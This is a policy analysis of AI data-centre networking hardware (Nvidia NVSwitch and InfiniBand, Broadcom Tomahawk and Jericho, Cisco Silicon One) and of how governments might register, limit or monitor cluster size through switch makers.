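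A rule on NVSwitch would mostly repeat a rule on the GPU. Nvidia designs both chips, the US government can regulate both, and customers usually buy them in the same order. A company that cannot get Nvidia's GPUs has no use for NVSwitches unless it has joined NVLink Fusion, and a company allowed to buy a GB200 rack needs the switches to make it work. A register of NVSwitches would add only a modest check, since switch trays shipped without matching GPUs might point to smuggled GPUs.

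NVLink Fusion makes a rule on Nvidia's switches less like a rule on its GPUs. Rebellions designs its accelerators in South Korea, and SK Telecom plans to run them in its own data centre with support from the Korean science ministry, according to a joint announcement of November 2026. A US rule that covered only Nvidia's GPUs would not affect that project, but a rule on NVLink chiplets and switches would, because every rack of these accelerators will depend on both. If Amazon and others carry out their plans to use NVLink Fusion, the US government could reach a growing share of the world's custom accelerators through Nvidia.

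This influence might not last if a government used it often. The partners have announced plans more often than finished products, and they could still switch to UALink or Ethernet. Nvidia's choice of UCIe makes switching easier, because a customer can keep most of its accelerator design and attach a different chiplet. If a government cut off one partner, the others would have a reason to prepare for being cut off too.

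### A limit on how many GPUs act as one machine

Unlike a simple ban on GPUs, a rule on NVSwitch could let a customer buy the GPUs but limit how many work as one machine. Nvidia already sells the Rubin generation in an eight-GPU version as well as the 72-GPU rack, so a government could permit the first and require a licence for the second.

The effect would be greatest for models with many experts, whose accelerators all exchange data with one another. If 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack each send equal amounts of data to the other 71, all of it travels over NVLink at 900 GB/s per GPU in each direction. If the 72 GPUs are instead split among nine servers of eight, 64 of each GPU's 71 destinations are in other servers, so 90% of the data has to use the scale-out network, at about 100 GB/s per GPU. The exchange then takes about eight times as long.

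Engineers can avoid part of this delay by overlapping communication with computation, or by sending each token (a fragment of text) to experts on only a few servers. In Nvidia's benchmarks, a GB300 NVL72 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro still produced more than 10 times as much text per GPU as eight-GPU B300 servers when each user received 70 to 100 tokens per second, the range where the rack's advantage is greatest. In an earlier comparison of the GB200 rack with B200 servers, Nvidia put the gain at up to three times. Nvidia wants to sell the larger system, so these figures are probably near the upper end of what customers see.

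Both benchmarks measure the running of finished models. A limit of eight GPUs per domain would make it slower and more expensive to serve the largest models to many users, whereas control over scale-out switches would mainly restrict large training runs. Such a limit could matter to a government worried about how many AI agents a rival can run at once.

The limit would constrain training less. A developer could still build a cluster of any size by connecting thousands of eight-GPU servers through Ethernet or InfiniBand. DeepSeek connected its H800s this way to train V3. Assuming 16 bytes per parameter and 80% usable memory, eight Rubin GPUs can hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 115 billion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for a full rack. Larger models would need more traffic over the slower network, but developers have trained such models on eight-GPU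 servers for years.

A hardware limit would be much harder to evade than a software one. On an eight-GPU board, the links run through the board to a few switch chips, and current boards have no NVLink connection to another board. An owner would have to redesign the board to add one. A 72-GPU rack with a software limit of eight already has the necessary wiring, so the limit would be only as strong as the firmware that enforced it. The advantage of a software limit is that a government could raise it for a customer it had come to trust, without anyone replacing the machines.

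Nvidia's plans would make a limit on domain size more important. A 72-GPU domain is nine times the size of an eight-GPU one, and the planned 1,152-GPU domain would be 144 times the size. Developers would probably begin to design models for domains that large, and those models would run poorly on small servers. A limit would also be easier to set before such domains are sold, because a rule on sales cannot cover racks that customers already have.

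## Nvidia's InfiniBand and Spectrum switches, the business that came from Mellanox

Nvidia sells InfiniBand switches under the name Quantum and Ethernet switches under the name Spectrum to join racks of accelerators into a cluster. Both lines come from Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020 after China approved the purchase with conditions.

### How InfiniBand is managed

An InfiniBand network depends on one program, the subnet manager, to set its routes, whereas Ethernet switches usually work out their own by exchanging information with their neighbours. The subnet manager runs on a server or on one of the switches, and a subnet is the set of switches and machines it manages.

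When the network starts up, the subnet manager explores it with special packets that need no addresses because they list the ports to pass through. It finds every switch and network card, each of which has a 64-bit identifier assigned at the factory. It then assigns addresses, calculates routes and writes a forwarding table into every switch. A machine without an address cannot exchange ordinary traffic with other machines on the network.

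If the manager fails, a standby copy takes over. Even with no manager, running jobs continue because the switches keep their forwarding tables, but new machines cannot join and the network cannot route around a broken cable.

The subnet manager also assigns partition keys, which determine which machines may communicate. Of a key's 16 bits, 15 give the partition number and the other marks a machine as a full or limited member. Full members can reach every machine in the partition, while limited members can reach only full members. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving network card discards any packet whose key is not on its list. Switches can make the same check at their ports. A cloud company can use this to let many customers reach a shared storage server but not one another.

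### Adding numbers in transit

InfiniBand switches can also do part of the arithmetic of training. Nvidia calls this SHARP, a name it also uses for the circuits in NVSwitch. When accelerators combine their gradients, each sends its numbers to the nearest switch, which adds them up and passes one total to the layer above. The switch at the top completes the sum and sends it back down.

In the ring method, each of n accelerators sends 2(n − 1)/n times its data over 2(n − 1) rounds. With 1,024 accelerators, that is almost twice the data and 2,046 rounds. With SHARP, each accelerator sends its data once. Even without SHARP, software can reduce the number of rounds by arranging the accelerators in a tree, so SHARP's main benefit for large exchanges is that each accelerator sends less data, at best half as much. SHARP does not help with the exchanges between experts, because they involve no sums.

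### Where a limit on cluster size could go

The subnet manager is the natural place to limit how many machines connect, since none can join without it. The InfiniBand standard already sets an unintended limit, because its 16-bit addresses leave 49,151 unreserved values for all the switches and machines in a subnet. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes a Google cloud service that can support up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs across several sites. An InfiniBand network of that size would need at least 20 subnets with routers between them.

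Nvidia licenses UFM, its management software for InfiniBand, by the number of devices managed, so a government could require Nvidia to check a customer's identity before selling a large licence. But the operator runs the subnet manager and can avoid this check by choosing OpenSM, an open-source manager that does the basic work without a UFM licence.

A lock in the switch would be harder to avoid. The forwarding table needs an entry for every address in the subnet, so firmware that allowed only 2,000 entries would limit the subnet to about that size, whichever subnet manager the operator used. The switch would also have to reject firmware without Nvidia's signature. Even then, an operator could build many small subnets and pass data between them through routers, or through servers with a network card in each subnet. An effective limit would have to cover those connections too.

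Partition keys can divide a cluster, but the operator sets them, as it does with NVLink partitions. Withholding SHARP, which lets the switches add up data from the accelerators, would only slow some exchanges, because the accelerators can do the additions themselves.

The subnet manager looks more useful for monitoring. To work, it needs a complete map of the subnet, including the factory identifier of every network card. An inspector could ask for that map and compare it with the operator's declaration. But an operator could hide accelerators by putting them in a second subnet, so the inspector would also have to count switches or follow cables.

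### The Quantum and Spectrum switches

Nvidia's newest InfiniBand generation has 800 Gb/s ports, a speed called XDR. The capacities below count one direction only, and the last column applies the k²/2 formula for a two-layer network without bottlenecks.

| Switch | Network | Ports | Capacity | Announced | Accelerators in two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum-2 QM9700 | InfiniBand | 64 at 400 Gb/s | 25.6 Tb/s | November 2021 | 2,048 |
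| Quantum-X800 Q3400 | InfiniBand | 144 at 800 Gb/s | 115.2 Tb/s | March 2024 | 10,368 |
| Spectrum-4 SN5600 | Ethernet | 64 at 800 Gb/s | 51.2 Tb/s | March 2022 | 2,048 |
| Spectrum-X Photonics, smaller model | Ethernet | 128 at 800 Gb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | March 2025 | 8,192 |
| Spectrum-X Photonics, larger model | Ethernet | 512 at 800 Gb/s | 409.6 Tb/s | March 2025 | 131,072 |

The Photonics models have the optical parts for their fibre connections next to the switch chip, which saves power. Nvidia announced an InfiniBand version at the same time, with the same number and speed of ports as the Q3400.

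Nvidia's Q3400 InfiniBand switch contains four switch chips, and each port spreads its 800 Gb/s across all of them. A full two-layer network of 10,368 accelerators needs 216 of these switches, or 864 chips, which is one chip for every 12 accelerators. The best Ethernet design with 102.4 Tb/s chips has one for every 43 accelerators. InfiniBand switches are also rarely used in ordinary data centres. A register of them would therefore give a better estimate of a cluster's size than a register of Ethernet switches, and each chip missing from it would leave fewer accelerators uncounted.

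Selling only switches with few ports would not cap the size of a cluster. A three-layer network of switches with k ports each connects up to k³/4 accelerators, so even the 64-port Quantum-2 could connect 65,536 of them if the operator divided the network into subnets.

Spectrum-X, which Nvidia introduced in May 2023, is a package of Spectrum switches, Nvidia network cards and software. The switches spread packets over many paths to avoid congestion, and the network cards put the data back in order. Buyers can use the switches with another company's cards, but may lose part of that benefit. They can also replace Nvidia's switch operating system with SONiC.

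### Who else sells InfiniBand or something like it

InfiniBand is an open standard, and several companies once built switches for it. Mellanox bought one of them, Voltaire, in 2011, and Intel bought the InfiniBand business of another, QLogic, in 2012. Outside China, Nvidia is now in practice the only supplier of InfiniBand switch chips, because the current switches that other brands sell also contain its chips.

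Intel used its acquisitions to develop Omni-Path, a rival network for supercomputers that does not connect directly to InfiniBand. It launched Omni-Path in 2015 at 100 Gb/s, abandoned the 200 Gb/s successor in 2019 and handed the technology to a new company, Cornelis Networks, in 2020. Cornelis released a 400 Gb/s generation, the CN5000, in June 2025, more than a year after Nvidia announced InfiniBand at twice that speed. Cornelis plans to add Ethernet to later products.

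HPE's Slingshot has been much more successful, at least in supercomputers. It came from Cray, a supercomputer maker that HPE bought in 2019, and combines Ethernet with HPE's own additions. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog post *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market*, machines with Slingshot provided 46.3% of the computing performance on the November 2025 Top500 list of supercomputers, including the three fastest. The post was researched with the AI search tool Perplexity, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. The list also leaves out most of the largest commercial AI clusters. HPE sells Slingshot mainly as part of its own supercomputers, so a cloud company leaving InfiniBand would more likely choose ordinary Ethernet.

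Nvidia, Cornelis and HPE are American, so the US government could regulate all three. The French supercomputer maker Eviden has developed a network called BXI, mainly for its own machines. Israel may also have some authority over Nvidia's switches, because a country can often restrict exports of technology developed on its territory. Nvidia counts about 5,900 employees in Israel as part of its supply chain for networking products, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator.

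### The move to Ethernet

According to a post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, InfiniBand had about 80% of the market for all data-centre switches in 2023, but that figure is plausible only for AI clusters, since Ethernet has long dominated ordinary data centres. By 2025, Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group, which left InfiniBand with less than a third.

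Ethernet's lead over InfiniBand grew again in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, which used Dell'Oro Group's figures. Dell'Oro has not published InfiniBand's share for that quarter or for the third, when Ethernet sales more than doubled.

Buyers have reasons to move to Ethernet. It lets them choose among suppliers, and their engineers already know it from the rest of the data centre. InfiniBand has also lost its advantage in port speed. Most switches sold for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026 had 800 Gb/s ports, the same as the newest InfiniBand, and makers were already sending customers samples with 1.6 Tb/s ports, according to Lightwave.

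InfiniBand is still growing fast, even though its share is falling. Nvidia said its InfiniBand business more than quadrupled in the year to the quarter ending in April 2026, as customers installed XDR equipment. That growth is measured from a low base, the quarter ending in April 2025. XDR sales rose sharply in the next quarter, when InfiniBand revenue nearly doubled. Nvidia's Ethernet business has also grown quickly, with Spectrum-X revenue reaching 2.6 times its year-earlier level in the quarter to July 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

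On the May call, Nvidia also said that Spectrum-X was larger than all its Ethernet peers combined. If Nvidia meant data-centre switches, IDC's figures for early 2026 contradict the claim, since Nvidia had $2.1 billion of a $10.0 billion market. Nvidia may be counting network cards and cables as well, or comparing itself with fewer rivals.

### What Nvidia earns from networking

Nvidia last published its networking revenue in dollars for the quarter to April 2026, when it was $14.8 billion. That was 199% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). The company then changed its reporting categories, and its new revenue table has no line for networking. For the next quarter, Nvidia gave only a growth rate of 18% over the previous quarter, which implies about $17.5 billion.

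| Quarter ending | Networking revenue | Data-centre revenue | Networking share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $5.0 billion | $39.1 billion | 13% |
| October 2025 | $8.2 billion | about $51 billion | 16% |
| January 2026 | about $11.0 billion | $62.3 billion | 18% |
| April 2026 | $14.8 billion | $75.2 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | about $17.5 billion | $89 billion | 20% |

Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If networking kept its 20% share of that revenue, it brought in about $21 billion.

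In its filing, Nvidia credits InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink with the growth in this revenue, but it does not publish how much each brought in. IDC's $2.1 billion for Ethernet switches is about a seventh of the $14.8 billion, although the two periods differ by a month. The remaining $12.7 billion or so covers InfiniBand, NVLink, network cards, cables and other parts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the accounts how many InfiniBand switches Nvidia sells.

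Nvidia's revenue figures don't show where its switches go, either. Customers with headquarters in China brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, although Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre GPUs to China in that period. That sum may include switches as well as graphics cards. Nvidia itself doesn't fully know who its final customers are. Three direct customers provided 54% of its revenue that quarter, but direct customers include manufacturers and distributors that sell to others. Nvidia uses order information, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate what these indirect customers buy. A duty to report the final location of every switch would have to cover the manufacturers and distributors too.

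### What the move changes for control

While InfiniBand dominated AI clusters, a rule on Nvidia alone would have covered most of their scale-out switches. A buyer that moves to Ethernet can choose switches from Nvidia, Arista, Cisco or a contract manufacturer. The US government can still regulate most of that market, but it would have to cover several companies. If Nvidia alone refused to sell to a buyer, the refusal would have much less effect than before.

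Nvidia keeps some of these customers by selling them Spectrum switches, but it has a weaker hold on them than on InfiniBand customers. A company that leaves InfiniBand has to replace its switches, its management software and often its network cards, while one that leaves Spectrum for a switch with a Broadcom chip can keep many of its cables and much of its software. If Nvidia or a government imposed a condition that customers disliked, such as a cap on the number of machines in a network, many could avoid it by ordering their next switches from another supplier.

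Nvidia's largest customers have the most freedom to use other suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors on the August call that customers can mix parts from different suppliers but that most lack the skills or the desire to do so. According to Nvidia, $40 billion of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter came from smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and national AI projects, which often buy a complete system from Nvidia. The other $49 billion came from the biggest cloud and internet companies, which have the engineers to build a network from other companies' switches and own many of the clusters large enough to train the most capable models. Conditions on Nvidia's switches alone would therefore constrain smaller buyers more than the companies to which a limit on very large clusters would mainly apply.

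Ethernet also makes clusters harder to monitor. An InfiniBand network cannot start without a program that identifies every machine in its subnet. Ethernet operators usually have central monitoring software too, but the network can work without it, and each operator chooses its own, so an inspector would have to deal with different records at each company.

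## Broadcom's Tomahawk and Jericho chips

A company that builds an AI cluster without Nvidia's switches will usually buy switches with Broadcom chips inside. About half the market for data-centre Ethernet switches depends on those chips. Broadcom makes the chips but not the switches. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in June 2026 that "we only do chips," according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

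### A chip for each kind of network

Broadcom sells three families of switch chip for AI clusters and has a fourth chip on the way.

| Chip | Main use | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | Scale-out, also scale-up | 102.4 Tb/s | In volume production since March 2026 |
| Tomahawk Ultra | Scale-up, supercomputers | 51.2 Tb/s | First deployments under way |
| Jericho4 | Scale-across | 51.2 Tb/s | In use at large cloud companies |
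| Tomahawk 7 | Successor to Tomahawk 6 | about 200 Tb/s | Design finished, planned for 2027 |

**Tomahawk 6** is the chip in Celestica's DS6005. Broadcom announced the first shipments in June 2025 (Broadcom, 2025) and volume production nine months later (Broadcom, 2026). The chip comes in two versions, one with 512 lanes (electrical connections) of 200 Gb/s and one with 1,024 lanes of 100 Gb/s. On an earnings call in September 2026, Broadcom's chip chief, Charlie Kawwas, said that nearly all the large AI companies for which Broadcom designs accelerators use Tomahawk 6, as do some that use other accelerators (Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

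The same chip can serve a scale-up network. One Tomahawk 6 can connect 512 accelerators directly, but each gets only 200 Gb/s. Giving each accelerator 7.2 Tb/s, as each GPU has in a GB200 rack, would take 36 chips, with one lane from every accelerator to every chip. That is one chip for every 14 accelerators, while the GB200 rack has one NVSwitch for every four GPUs. Fewer chips are needed because a Tomahawk 6 carries about 3.6 times as much data as an NVSwitch of that generation.

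**Tomahawk Ultra** has half the capacity but a shorter delay, 250 nanoseconds, according to Broadcom's launch announcement (2025). A Broadcom manager explained in DGT Tech's *Broadcom Aims to Reimagine the Ethernet Switch for HPC and AI* that designers of ordinary data-centre switches concentrated on moving large packets. Accelerators that read one another's memory send many small packets, and headers make up a significant share of each. In a packet with 256 bytes of data, a standard 46-byte header takes up 15% of the total. Tomahawk Ultra can reduce the header to 10 bytes, or 4%.

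The chip also avoids losing packets. If a packet arrives damaged, the device at the other end of that link resends it, so the original sender does not have to. A device transmits only when the next one has confirmed it has buffer space. Like Nvidia's SHARP, Tomahawk Ultra can add up data from several accelerators, and Broadcom says this works with any company's accelerators.

**Jericho4** links data centres more than 100 kilometres apart, according to Broadcom (2025). It needs deep buffers to work over that distance. Light takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 kilometres of fibre, so when a congested switch signals the sender to pause, data keeps arriving for about a millisecond while the signal travels out and the data already in the fibre comes in. At 3.2 Tb/s, the speed of one Jericho4 port, that is about 400 megabytes. Jericho4 can buffer that much because it uses high-bandwidth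 memory, the kind found in accelerators, as GIXtools' *Broadcom expands AI networking portfolio with Jericho4 Ethernet fabric router* reported.

Many Jericho4 chips can work together as one router with up to 36,000 ports. Each chip can encrypt the traffic on every port at full speed. With encryption on, an inspector who tapped the fibre between two sites could measure the traffic but not read it, so closer monitoring would have to happen inside the data centres.

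Broadcom's launch dates may not show when its chips entered use. It announced in July 2025 that Tomahawk Ultra was shipping, but Kawwas said deployments were only starting in the quarter that began in August 2026. Broadcom used "ships" in the headline of its Jericho4 announcement but wrote in the text that customers were receiving samples. Tan said in June 2026 that several large cloud companies were using Jericho3 and Jericho4, but did not say how much of each.

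In September, Tan said Broadcom had just sent the finished design of Tomahawk 7 to be manufactured. The company had earlier told investors to expect the chip in 2027, according to MarketBeat. Tomahawk 6 took about nine months from first samples to volume production, so large numbers of Tomahawk 7 switches are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### What the buyer receives

Broadcom usually sells these chips to equipment builders and supplies a software development kit (SDK) with them. The SDK is a library that turns an instruction such as "send packets for this address to port 12" into settings for the chip. It runs on an ordinary processor inside the switch. When the switch starts, the SDK also loads firmware into small processors on the chip, which adjust the links and collect measurements.

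Broadcom keeps most of the documentation and software for its switch chips closed. Switch builders have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get detailed documentation for the newest chips, and the firmware comes as compiled code. SONiC, the open-source operating system, controls switch chips through an open interface, but Broadcom supplies its side of that interface as a compiled library. An operator that runs SONiC on a Tomahawk switch therefore depends on code it normally cannot read. Broadcom does publish the parts of its software that run inside the Linux kernel, and in 2018 it released an open-source SDK for the first Tomahawk chip.

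The software licence restricts the kit to Broadcom's own chips. This restriction is only contractual, so Broadcom can sue a customer that breaks the terms, but the switch will continue to work.

It is unclear from public information whether the chips reject firmware that Broadcom has not signed. In its announcements of the three current families, Broadcom describes encryption and congestion control but mentions no signature check, feature key or remote connection. This is only weak evidence that the chips lack these features, because press releases often leave out such details. Equipment builders can make the switch's main processor reject an unsigned operating system, but then the builder or the operator controls the keys, rather than Broadcom.

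### What Broadcom can do after the sale

A Tomahawk chip has no connection of its own to Broadcom. It takes its settings from the processor beside it, and the operator decides what that processor sends outside the data centre. According to Broadcom's slide deck *High Performance Ethernet* (2025), Tomahawk Ultra has programmable tools for measuring traffic. The operator collects the results and would normally share them with Broadcom only to get help with a fault.

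Broadcom influences switches already in use mainly through support. It fixes faults and adds features in new versions of the SDK, and it could put a limit on cluster size into one of them. Operators could avoid the limit by keeping the old version, but they would miss later fixes. A builder designing its first switch around a new chip has less choice because it cannot program the chip without the matching SDK. Broadcom could refuse to supply the SDK, although a leaked copy would probably work unless the chip itself checked for permission.

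A government could ask Broadcom to build stronger locks into future chips. Locks that need new circuits would probably come too late for Tomahawk 7, whose design is finished. Broadcom introduced Tomahawk 5 in 2022 and Tomahawk 6 in 2025, and plans Tomahawk 7 for 2027. At that pace, the chip after Tomahawk 7 would arrive in 2029 or 2030. A lock could come sooner if existing chips already have circuits for checking signatures and need only new firmware.

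### Scale-up Ethernet

Broadcom wants companies to use Ethernet inside the rack, where Nvidia uses NVLink. In 2025 it published Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE), a specification for sending memory reads and writes between accelerators over Ethernet. Broadcom says that with SUE and Tomahawk Ultra, data takes less than 400 nanoseconds to travel between accelerators, including the time in the switch. The company also offers SUE-Lite, a version that uses less space and power on the accelerator.

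The SUE specification is public, so a company can build SUE into its accelerator without buying a chiplet from Broadcom, and other switch makers can support it. Broadcom has no equivalent of the NVLink chiplet, which Nvidia could withhold from a company that designs its own accelerators.

In October 2025, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, started a broader effort called Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). ESUN covers how switches in a scale-up network format packets, forward them and prevent losses. A related group works on the accelerator's side, starting from SUE. ESUN's founding members included Broadcom, AMD, Arista, Cisco, Marvell, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Membership is weak evidence of adoption, since Nvidia joined while continuing to build its racks around NVLink.

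When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their accelerator partnership in October 2025, they said the racks would rely on Broadcom's Ethernet for both scale-up and scale-out. Intel said Tomahawk Ultra could connect up to 64 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in a rack. Kawwas said customers that design accelerators with Broadcom already use Tomahawk 6 for scale-up, and used Tomahawk 5 before it.

These companies are adopting Ethernet switches but not necessarily SUE, because an accelerator can send messages in its own format through an Ethernet switch. For example, HPE announced a Tomahawk 6 switch for AMD's Helios rack that carries the messages of UALink, the rival open standard, over Ethernet.

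Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reported on December 4 that Marvell would concentrate on Ethernet for scale-up, including UALink over Ethernet, instead of native UALink switches. Ethernet now looks like the main alternative to NVLink for companies that buy their scale-up switches. That should put more Broadcom chips in each cluster, but also attract more competitors, since they can all build to the same standards.

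### How far a rule on Broadcom would reach

A rule on Broadcom would affect many companies that compete with one another. Eleven equipment builders endorsed Tomahawk Ultra in the launch announcement, including Arista, HPE and seven Taiwanese companies. Arista has also put Tomahawk 6 into its 7060XE7 switches, according to ServerNews' *СЖО и 1,6 Тбит/с на порт* (2026), and the Israeli company DriveNets has announced two systems that use the chip, according to Telecompaper's *DriveNets prepares Q3 release of Tomahawk 6-powered rack systems*. Broadcom reaches AI clusters without Nvidia equipment through contract manufacturers and white-box makers, according to DIGITIMES's *展會觀察：COMPUTEX 2026 AI互連跨入多機櫃Fabric 光銅分工牽動三大晶片廠布局* (2026).

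Broadcom is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so the US government could place a condition on its sales to all these builders without asking Taiwan or Israel to pass a law. China also has some influence and has attached conditions to Broadcom's mergers.

Broadcom does less well on the test of having no ready substitute. In June 2026, Tan called Tomahawk 6 the only 100-terabit Ethernet switch chip then shipping, but Cisco had announced one with the same capacity in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026). Marvell's Teralynx T100, which Morgan covered in July, is another competitor, and Nvidia sells Spectrum switches. A US rule could cover these companies too.

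Changing suppliers takes time, though. Tomahawk Ultra fits the same socket as Tomahawk 5, and the Taiwanese builder UfiSpace said this shortened its development. A builder moving to a Cisco or Marvell chip would have to design a new circuit board and adapt its software to a different SDK. If Broadcom suddenly cut off a builder, the builder would probably lose many months of sales, but with a few years' warning it could prepare a second product line.

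Broadcom can easily count its chips, but it knows more about where some of them go than others. It knows a great deal about the six customers for which it designs accelerators. In September, Tan told investors how much computing capacity, measured in electrical power, Broadcom expects to supply to Anthropic: 1 gigawatt in 2026, another 5 in 2027 and 10 more in 2028. He also said the company considers whether customers will be able to install its chips on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). To make such forecasts, Broadcom has to follow how quickly these customers get land, power and buildings.

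For other clusters, Broadcom may know only which builder bought the chips, so a register would also need the builders' delivery records. The customers Broadcom knows best are also the easiest for a government to find by other means, because they announce their gigawatt-scale projects.

### Telling AI switches from ordinary ones

Even a complete register would mix AI clusters with ordinary data centres. GIXtools' *Broadcom’s 102.4 Tbps Tomahawk 6 targets million-XPU AI clusters* noted that equipment makers have used Tomahawk chips in data-centre switches for a decade. A rule that covered every Tomahawk would apply to banks, web hosts and much of the ordinary cloud, though a government could try to narrow it.

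The simplest rule would be a speed threshold. Setting it at 102.4 Tb/s would mostly affect AI buyers today, because few ordinary data centres need the newest generation of chips. But a developer could still use the previous generation, and lowering the threshold to 51.2 Tb/s to cover those chips would also cover many more ordinary switches. The developer could then turn to 25.6 Tb/s chips. A three-layer network for 131,072 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each would need about 20,480 of them, compared with 3,072 of the newest chips. That many switches would be expensive to buy and run, but the cluster would still be possible.

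A fixed speed limit would also become less accurate every year. Ordinary data centres tend to adopt a fast chip a few years after AI clusters do, so a limit that separated the two in 2026 might apply mostly to ordinary buyers by 2030. A regulator could keep raising the limit, but that would exempt chips that are still good for training.

Port count has a similar problem, because large cloud companies also want many ports per chip in their ordinary networks to save on switches and cables. It is also easier to misreport. An operator can split a fast port into several slower ones, so a rule would have to count the most ports the chip can support rather than the sockets on the front of the switch.

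Defining which chips a rule covers by their special features works better for some chips than for others. Few ordinary data centres need Tomahawk Ultra's 10-byte headers or its ability to add up data in transit. A rule that covered chips with both features would catch scale-up networks for AI, along with some scientific supercomputers, whose operators could apply for exemptions. But it would miss Tomahawk 6, which customers already use for scale-up. Broadcom could also sell a version of Tomahawk Ultra without one of these features if customers wanted to avoid the rule. Tomahawk Ultra's protections against packet loss would be a poor criterion because they are part of a wider Ethernet standard and will probably appear in many ordinary chips.

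Jericho4 is hard to single out by its features, because telephone and internet companies also need the deep buffers and long reach that make it useful for training across several sites. Nokia uses the chip in its routers, and the software company Arrcus listed links for 5G mobile networks among its uses. To tell these buyers apart, a regulator would have to look at what each link connects.

The number of switches per machine is a more reliable sign. An AI cluster with 10,000 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each would need about 235 chips of 102.4 Tb/s for a two-layer network without bottlenecks. An ordinary data centre with 10,000 servers might need only about 33 of the same chips, if each server had 200 Gb/s and the links between the layers had a third of the total capacity of the links to the servers. An unusually high number of switches for the size of a site would therefore be a reason to ask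 questions.

This test requires information that Broadcom does not have for most sites, such as the number of servers and the building where each switch ends up. A cloud company could also order 235 chips for an ordinary data centre with about 70,000 servers, so the number of chips alone does not show that an order is for an AI cluster. A buyer trying to hide a cluster could split its order among several builders, and only someone who could combine all the builders' records would notice.

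Broadcom already reports AI networking separately from ordinary business networking in its results. In the quarter to early August 2026, custom accelerators made up 73% of its $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue, which leaves about $4.5 billion for AI networking, including optical parts as well as switch chips. Broadcom does not publish how it decides which networking sales count as AI. Its classification may be fairly accurate for sales to the largest AI companies and closer to a guess for chips that go through builders with many kinds of customer. A government could start by asking Broadcom for its method, and then require builders to state the intended use and location of large orders, with inspections to check a sample of the answers.

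## Cisco, Marvell and the newer designers

An order that made Broadcom or Nvidia refuse a buyer would achieve little if another company could soon supply a comparable chip. Cisco and Marvell already sell fast Ethernet chips for scale-out networks, and several smaller companies are designing chips for scale-up networks. Most of these companies are American, so a US rule that covered them all would leave a buyer with far fewer options than an order to a single company would.

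### Cisco's Silicon One

Cisco long designed switch chips only for its own equipment. In December 2019 it introduced Silicon One, its first chips for sale to other companies. An executive said at the time that the vast majority would still go into Cisco's own 8000 routers, according to CRN's *Cisco Intros Cisco Silicon One*.

According to Cisco's blog post on the project, Meta bought the bare 12.8 Tb/s Silicon One chip, built the Wedge400C switch around it with its contract manufacturer, and ran its own operating system on the switch. Meta had already designed a sister model, the Wedge400, with a Broadcom chip. Cisco announced the Silicon One chip in October 2020, and the Wedge400C was in full production about a year later. A buyer working alone would probably need longer, because the engineers probably started before the announcement and had help from Cisco's hardware and software teams.

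Cisco (2026) announced the Silicon One G300 in February 2026. It has a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s, the same as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. In the chip's data sheet, Cisco (2026) lists 512 lanes and recommends the chip for both scale-out and scale-up networks. A builder would therefore need the same number of chips from Cisco as from Broadcom. The G300 also works with SONiC, so an operator that already runs SONiC could keep much of its software.

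Reports differ on how far deliveries of Cisco's G300 have progressed. Narcisi (2026) reported in *OCP 2026* on October 12 that the first switches with the chip were shipping. On the same day, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* that Cisco was shipping the chip in volume. AiSeek's *Cisco Advances High-Speed Data Center Silicon to 102.4T* (2026), an automated summary of Cisco's announcement, describes it as available for sampling. Cisco is probably making early deliveries. Tomahawk 6 took nine months to go from first shipments to volume production, and at that pace the G300 would reach volume production in mid-2027.

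Cisco could probably supply one buyer that Broadcom refused, but not all of Broadcom's customers. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges* that Cisco expects $9 billion of AI infrastructure revenue from the largest cloud companies in the fiscal year ending in July 2027. Broadcom's AI networking sales were about $4.5 billion in one quarter, an annual rate of about $18 billion. Much of Cisco's revenue comes from complete switches, which cost more than the chips inside them, so its share of chips is smaller than these figures suggest. Cisco also depends on TSMC, which makes the G300 on a 3-nanometre process, according to The Stack. During a shortage, Cisco could not quickly get many more wafers.

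Some Cisco switches would not help a buyer that Nvidia had refused. The Nexus 9100 models contain Nvidia's Spectrum chips, as Narcisi noted, and Nvidia could supply those chips on the condition that Cisco also refuse the buyer.

### What Cisco's switches check when they start

Cisco has built stronger protections into its switches than Broadcom is known to have put in its chips. According to a Cisco white paper (2023), each Nexus 9000 data-centre switch contains a tamper-resistant security chip, in which Cisco stores a certificate with the switch's product and serial numbers during manufacture. The matching secret key never leaves the chip, so another device can't easily impersonate the switch.

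When the switch starts, the security chip checks the signature on the first small program before the processor runs it. That program checks the next one, and so on up to Cisco's operating system, NX-OS. The switch also compares the identifiers of its main components, including the switch chip, with a list that Cisco recorded at the factory. If they don't match, the switch doesn't finish starting up. In some newer devices, tampering can lead to automatic isolation or shutdown, according to Cisco's *Trust in Physical Infrastructure for Service Providers Solution Overview* (2026).

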